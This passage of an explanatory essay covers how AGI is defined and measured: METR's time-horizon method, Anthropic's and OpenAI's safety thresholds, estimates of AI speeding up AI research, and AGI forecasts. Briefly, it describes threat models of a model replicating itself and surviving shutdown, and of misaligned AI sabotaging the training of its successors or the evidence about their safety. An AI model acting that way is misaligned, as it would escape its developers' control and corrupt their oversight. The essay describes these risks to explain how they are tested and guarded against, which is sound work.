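The four-hour figure is a time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

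METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work quickly. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8), while the ordinary average is about 4.7 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

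The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply P falls as t grows. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is ½.

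Suppose a model has a time horizon of 4 hours and β is 0.7. The curve gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | log₂ h − log₂ t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 20% |

In practice, METR starts with data on which attempts succeeded and looks for the values of h and β that best fit that data.

The model in the example has an 80% horizon of one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that recent models' 80% horizons are between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore expect a model to handle only tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

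A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, not how long the model can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model might finish a task that takes a person four hours in less than one. A model could also spend a whole day on trivial jobs without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

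A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user would learn more from knowing which of these groups a job belonged to than from the average.

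### Longer horizons, less certainty

By the start of 2026, the best models were running out of difficult tasks in METR's collection. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks, the results give little information about its limit.

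Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is rough because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. In September, Huxiu gave Astra a 50% figure of 12 hours. The model had the same name in both cases, so the choice of tasks and method may explain much of the difference.

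Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. This figure also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. Forecasters extend this trend to predict when AGI will arrive, so changing METR's tasks can change their predictions.

### What the time horizon misses

The human completion times are one source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, so if a person gives up after ten hours, those hours don't count and the task looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual differences between people could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to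 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR suspects a bias in the opposite direction. The people it times are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, so an employee who knew the project would be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do work that takes that employee eight hours.

Time may also be an inconsistent measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that it fits the data better than a straight line or a hyperbolic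 curve, but a better fit wouldn't make every doubling an equal gain in ability.

The most common complaint, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also makes, is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. Its main tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

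Companies' own data suggest that the gap is large. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam's calculation that AI can do real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. But the objection is weaker for some dangers than for most jobs. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so hacking is more like METR's tasks than managing a team is.

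Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will keep improving.

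Cotra points out that a small bug is best fixed by one person, because each step depends on the last, while a team can divide up a six-month software project. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might handle much longer projects even if no single agent had a longer horizon. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires someone to understand all of it. But METR's working definition of AGI includes projects that last months, so a team of agents might meet it sooner than one agent's horizon would suggest.

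### Tests for replication and automated research

METR studies autonomy because it might lead to loss of control. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR's work on capabilities aims to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to this. The time horizon is a general measure, so evaluators also test for specific dangers.

A self-replication test is meant to detect whether a model could keep itself running without its developer's permission. The model would have to copy itself to another computer, obtain money or computing power, and recover if someone shut down a copy. If it could do all of this, switching off the developer's own machines would no longer stop it. Evaluators can test each step separately in a closed environment.

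Tests of automated AI research are meant to detect whether AI could speed up its own development. An evaluator can give a model research problems that human experts have also attempted, as in RE-Bench, part of METR's task collection. An evaluator can also look for signs that research inside a company has become faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* warns that many years of normal progress could happen within months. A company might then have a model with dangerous abilities before it had built the tests and safeguards for them.

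Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and preparation, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind didn't require the next level of safeguards. The same update added a threshold for AI research. The current policy has no separate threshold for replication.

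### Anthropic's four thresholds

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep current protections, such as filters, access controls and security for the model's files, or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
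| New chemical and biological weapons | AI can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon | Apply those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on likely threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that has sensitive access and some capacity for independent action and deception | Report on the AI's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong case that AI won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
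| Automated research | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI automation has probably helped double the pace of AI progress | Strengthen security, record all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish reviewed risk reports | Make a strong case that users, employees and the AI itself are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The misalignment threshold depends on both what a model can do and where people use it. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same abilities would be less worrying in a model that only answered questions about cooking.

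Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. Suppose computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold improvement in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough to double the pace, because research also depends on computing power.

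### The weaker promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. Under the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now treats the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry as a goal, and says it can't commit to following them alone.

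In the current version, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would wait until it matched them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, including a close race against a reckless rival, but doesn't promise to. OpenAI's promise to stop competing doesn't cover such a race either.

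Anthropic no longer promises a delay when a model reaches the weapons thresholds. It plans to maintain its protections against weapons misuse whatever competitors do, so the lack of a promised delay doesn't mean it would release an unprotected model. But Anthropic could change this plan more easily than a promise to stop. It describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments".

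The new policy did add some scrutiny. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information, Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a fuller version.

### What counts as twice as fast

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold it then used for AI research, but said that this judgment had become harder to make and more subjective than it would like. It later changed the definition of the threshold twice more.

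In April, Anthropic clarified that doubling the pace of progress meant doubling the rate at which AI's abilities improve, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI's contribution wouldn't be enough if overall progress had not accelerated. Suppose new ideas had become harder to find, and progress would have slowed to half its pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not have crossed its threshold. The company wanted the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might continue without speeding up.

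In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, which gave a most likely figure slightly under two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

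Outsiders can't fully check this result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the public evidence depends on internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

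In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

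Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if it has doubled the pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both computing power and people. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra suggests a speed-up of about ten times, but is very uncertain.

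If that is roughly right, the April clarification mattered a great deal, because under the other reading, which counted researchers' productivity, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold well before its overall progress doubled. The wording of a definition can affect when a safety obligation begins, but this definition was of a dangerous capability, not of powerful AI.

### Powerful AI or separate threats?

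Amodei's description and Anthropic's thresholds overlap. One threshold is AI that could replace all of the company's researchers, and such AI would have much of the intelligence and independence he described. According to Huxiu, Anthropic defines AGI by the acceleration of research, which matches this threshold better than it matches Amodei's essays. But the thresholds don't include the term "powerful AI", and a model could cross some of them while remaining far below his standard. For example, it could help someone make a known biological weapon without being able to write good novels or work alone for a week.

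The order of events also favours separate threat models as the explanation. Anthropic published its first policy, including the replication trigger, more than a year before *Machines of Loving Grace*. It downgraded that trigger in the same month that Amodei published a definition emphasising long periods of independent work. We would expect the opposite change if the definition had shaped the policy. In early 2026, Amodei repeated his definition and Anthropic rewrote the policy within about a month of each other. The unchanged definition can't easily explain the rewrite, which Anthropic attributed to competition.

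The threshold for AI research is harder to explain, because Anthropic added it in the month the essay appeared. Anthropic said it did so because rapid advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. Amodei's definition and the threshold could both reflect the same expectation about where AI is heading, without either causing the other. OpenAI defines AGI economically and also has thresholds for AI self-improvement, so Anthropic's definition is less likely to be the cause.

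OpenAI's definition of AGI probably helped shape GDPval, but METR's time horizon suggests that benchmarks can also influence ideas about AGI. METR developed the measure as part of its work on dangerous autonomy, and Amodei later used the results as evidence that powerful AI was approaching.

### What autonomy leaves out

A model can be dangerous without working alone. Suppose a chatbot can answer difficult questions about biology but loses track of any task with more than a few steps. Someone trying to make a weapon could do the planning, ask one question at a time and correct the chatbot when it went wrong. The chatbot would have a short time horizon, but it might still supply the knowledge the person lacked. Anthropic's weapons thresholds can cover this danger because they concern how much a model helps people, whether or not it can work alone.

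Gradual social effects don't require long tasks either. A model that talks to 100 million people for two minutes a day could influence an election or make many of them emotionally dependent on it. Each conversation might look harmless, so the damage would be visible only across the whole population. METR's overview of AGI cites evidence that AI can write more persuasive material than people, though reaching an audience may be harder than writing the material.

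Job losses can also begin with short tasks. If a call centre's work consists of ten-minute calls, an AI that handles each call reliably could replace most of the staff without completing a day-long project. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for social effects of this kind, which the company leaves to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

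## Forecasts: how the definition moves the date

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, has since 2001 given even odds that it will exist by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Nobody can check a forecast like this without knowing what counts as AGI. A forecast could also oblige OpenAI to help a rival, because its charter's promise to do so depends on the rival's chance of building AGI within two years.

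### One survey, two dates

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and they described that event in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
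- Full automation of labour arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions were about what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116.

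The second date was 69 years later than the first, and the gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also more than 60 years. The second date should not be later, because a surgeon's job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do the surgeon's job too.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. If either of the last two explanations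 is right, some respondents gave dates for a different event from the one in the question.

Even with the definition fixed, the date depended on how the survey asked for it. The survey gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years. Their answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in about 2040. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities, and their answers put the same chance 34 years away, in about 2057. Answers that differ this much probably weren't firm beliefs, and the respondents were experts in AI but not necessarily in forecasting.

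The survey is now three years old, and its dates were already shifting quickly. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. Respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, most often one in computing and mathematics. More recent forecasters expect AI to automate programming first.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting lists eight definitions. Sarma and colleagues themselves mostly use the first, which comes from OpenAI's charter.

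| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | AI does most economically valuable work at least as well as people |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI does most professions at least as well as a typical person |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across the main mental abilities |
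| Autonomous goal pursuit | AI forms and pursues complex goals without people choosing its methods |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI automates nearly all AI research |
| Scientific research automation | AI does original science at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

The second definition has the same name as the one Grace and colleagues used but is much weaker, because doing most professions as well as a typical person is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The review's summary gives the survey's wording correctly, but a later chapter uses the weaker version when it discusses the 69-year gap. The summary also describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore. A reader who relied on those passages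 would think that 2047 was the date for a far easier milestone and that the gap had an obvious explanation.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. First, a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely, and finally it has a measurable effect on productivity, jobs or national security. American factories became more productive only two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. AI could spread faster, since a company can offer software to the whole world at once. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

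Sarma and colleagues would base safety measures on the first stage, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it. Education and employment policy can wait for the later stages, when governments have evidence of how jobs are changing. This is an argument against using even an accurate economic forecast to schedule safety tests.

Definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

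### A model car and an exam

Public forecasting sites can't leave the definition vague, because someone eventually has to decide who was right. Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of its users, has a long-running question about the first general AI system. The system must pass four tests:

- convince judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation that includes text, images and audio
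- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic hands or something similar
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews

This is a test of breadth, since brilliant programming can't make up for a failed subject or an unfinished car. It is harder than the charter's definition in one respect, because a system that did most of the world's office work would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car. It is easier in others. For example, a system might pass all four tests and be unable to manage a week's work for an employer, because none of the tests takes that long.

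Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They consider Metaculus's criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI, and they suspect that forecasts will be earlier for any question with a checkable answer than for a broad idea of AGI. Such a question has to name particular tests, and passing those is easier than being able to do everything.

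### Milestones instead of AGI

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, has mostly stopped using the term AGI in its forecasts because people define it so differently. It uses narrower milestones instead, three of which matter most here.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone, the automated coder, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

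The third milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this more concrete by asking whether a system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system doesn't have to do all those jobs at once, since there may not be enough computing power, and employers don't have to use it. The test therefore measures breadth of ability by the share of jobs a system could automate.

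Forecasts for these milestones have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, expected the automated coder in mid-2032. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. The group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less because of new evidence. By April 2026 the group's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

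These forecasts originally relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on the companies' revenue.

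If AGI is defined by revenue, its forecast date depends heavily on the revenue threshold. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and that total was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A threshold of $100 billion a year would be passed almost five years earlier, in early 2027. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI.

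### The move to 2027

On November 10, 2026, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

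The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. Roughly, METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the historical pace, and it attributed 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI. AI would therefore add 0.72, bringing the pace to 1.72.

They then estimated when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

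| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up for each point on an index of capabilities | July or December 2027 |
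| Use a simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for further automation, which would speed up the research that leads to more automation. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

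The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. If that evidence is misleading, several of the dates are wrong. METR's estimate was also very surprising. In August, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. This could mean that the model underestimates progress or that METR's estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues have mostly looked for faults in the model. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

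Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had more than one plausible interpretation. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. The evidence supports a large move towards earlier dates, but a 2027 date depends heavily on one company's recent progress.

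### Would OpenAI have to help a rival?

The charter's two-year period, counted from December 2026, runs to the end of 2028. Whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI by then depends on which milestone counts as AGI.

| Milestone | Forecast | Better-than-even chance by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | No |
| Machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 | No |
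| Metaculus's version of AGI | About 2033 | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Probably |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |

The forecast for top-expert-dominating AI stops a year before the charter's two-year period ends. The most confident author's estimate is already above 50% at that point. The least confident author would need to add more than a 15% chance for 2028 alone to pass 50%, which seems likely for someone who expects a superhuman researcher in 2027.

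The forecasts in the table differ partly because people made them at different times. The survey dates from 2023, the Metaculus figure from early 2026 and the last two forecasts from November. Comparing forecasts that the same people made at the same time shows the effect of the definition more clearly. The survey's two dates were 69 years apart. Lifland and colleagues' two milestones may be only a year or so apart, because they expect a superhuman researcher to speed up progress towards everything else. On their view, choosing the wrong definition would not change the date by much. For anyone who expects AI to improve steadily, the choice of definition could decide whether OpenAI has to act this decade or several decades later.

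None of these milestones quite matches the charter's "most economically valuable work". Top-expert-dominating AI is the closest, but its test covers only remote jobs. If those jobs earned 40% of all wages, an AI that could do 95% of them would cover only 38%, so it would not outperform people at most work unless physical work was excluded. A forecast that included physical work would also depend on better robots. The superhuman AI researcher is even further from the charter, since it might replace every researcher at an AI company without being able to do a hospital's accounts.

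The promise also concerns one particular project, while these forecasts cover whichever company builds AGI first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one lab builds AGI by the end of 2028, and a five-in-six chance that Anthropic would be among them if any did. Anthropic's chance is then exactly 50%, so the condition isn't met, even though AGI is more likely than not. OpenAI would also have to judge that Anthropic shared its values and took safety seriously.

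The November forecasts give OpenAI reason to work out now whether its condition applies. OpenAI could reasonably answer no, but it would first have to state which work it counts and whose forecast it trusts.

### What forecasts have changed

OpenAI defines AGI by paid work, but its own plans set dates for automated research. It aims to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second date falls within the charter's two-year period, but the charter's promise to help a rival doesn't cover OpenAI's own progress.

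These targets can influence what OpenAI measures. To know whether it has an automated researcher, the company needs to test how well AI designs experiments, writes code and interprets results. A safety team worried about self-improvement would need similar tests, so the targets don't establish why OpenAI runs them. But the targets do show that OpenAI has not planned its research around the charter's definition alone.

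Under Anthropic's current policy, as Cotra summarises it, the threshold for accelerated research applies if the company observes progress at twice the earlier pace or *expects* it. Anthropic could therefore have to strengthen its safeguards because of a forecast, before research had accelerated. The forecast would be about the pace of research, so Anthropic wouldn't need a date for AGI.

The United States Congress made AGI a subject of military planning. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the secretary of defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December, when negotiators from both chambers agreed on the annual defence bill, the committee had become the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on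 artificial general intelligence* (2025). The defence bill became law on December 18.

The committee's name no longer mentions AGI, but its work still covers it. Senior Pentagon officials will use the committee to develop policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI, and for reducing their risks, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI. The committee must also study how the technology is likely to develop. ARI, an advocacy group that supported the law, says the subjects include timelines for AGI and rival countries' progress towards it. The policies also cover systems "approaching" AGI, according to a summary by ETO, a project that tracks emerging technology. The committee can therefore begin work before anyone declares that AGI exists, whereas the weakness of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was that it depended on such a declaration.

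Here the idea of AGI did lead an institution to examine risks. The law's direct effect on AI companies is limited because, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) notes, it applies mainly to the government. It doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to run particular tests. Congress also asked the committee to study the question of when AGI might arrive and didn't adopt a date itself.

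The committee's timetable may be too slow if the recent forecasts are right. The law required the secretary to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be inadequate if transformative abilities arrived in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Quarterly meetings are better than annual ones, but the AI Futures Project made its sharpest forecast change in less than three months. The committee's report is due only a month before the earliest of the project's new dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

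## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: which risks trigger safeguards

OpenAI uses its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to decide when a model needs safeguards. The decision doesn't require a forecast of AGI or a declaration that it has arrived. The first version of the framework appeared in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a new version, but version 2 was still the latest in early December.

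Version 2 opens with OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but none of its thresholds mentions AGI. OpenAI (2023) wrote in the introduction to the first version that it was becoming more careful "as our systems get closer to AGI". Getting closer to AGI is a reason to have a safety framework, but it doesn't indicate which dangers to test for.

### From a threat to a test

OpenAI chooses its tests by starting from a harm. It writes a threat model, identifies the abilities that would make the harm meaningfully more likely, and sets thresholds at those abilities. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

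OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles to a novice making biological weapons is a lack of practical laboratory skill, such as the ability to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this skill with 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats a score of 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile would get, as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. It also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. OpenAI tests this skill because a weapon-maker would need it, though laboratories also pay people for it.

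Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI considers a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar threshold measures the damage a system could do, rather than the profit it could earn, which was the test in the Microsoft contract.

### The three Tracked Categories

OpenAI tests three capability areas, which it calls Tracked Categories, at each covered release. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that could open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

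| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without people | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
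| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model during development and have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In all three categories, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

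For the biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous assistant without any single model seeming to add much.

The self-improvement thresholds come closest to the charter's definition of AGI because they compare a model with an employee. But they cover only one kind of job, which OpenAI chose because faster research could produce new dangers before the company's oversight could catch up. The Critical threshold is also very high. If a generation of progress took 20 weeks in 2024, it would have to take four weeks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace. A lab could cross it and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, although the two companies measure progress differently.

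### What counts as enough protection

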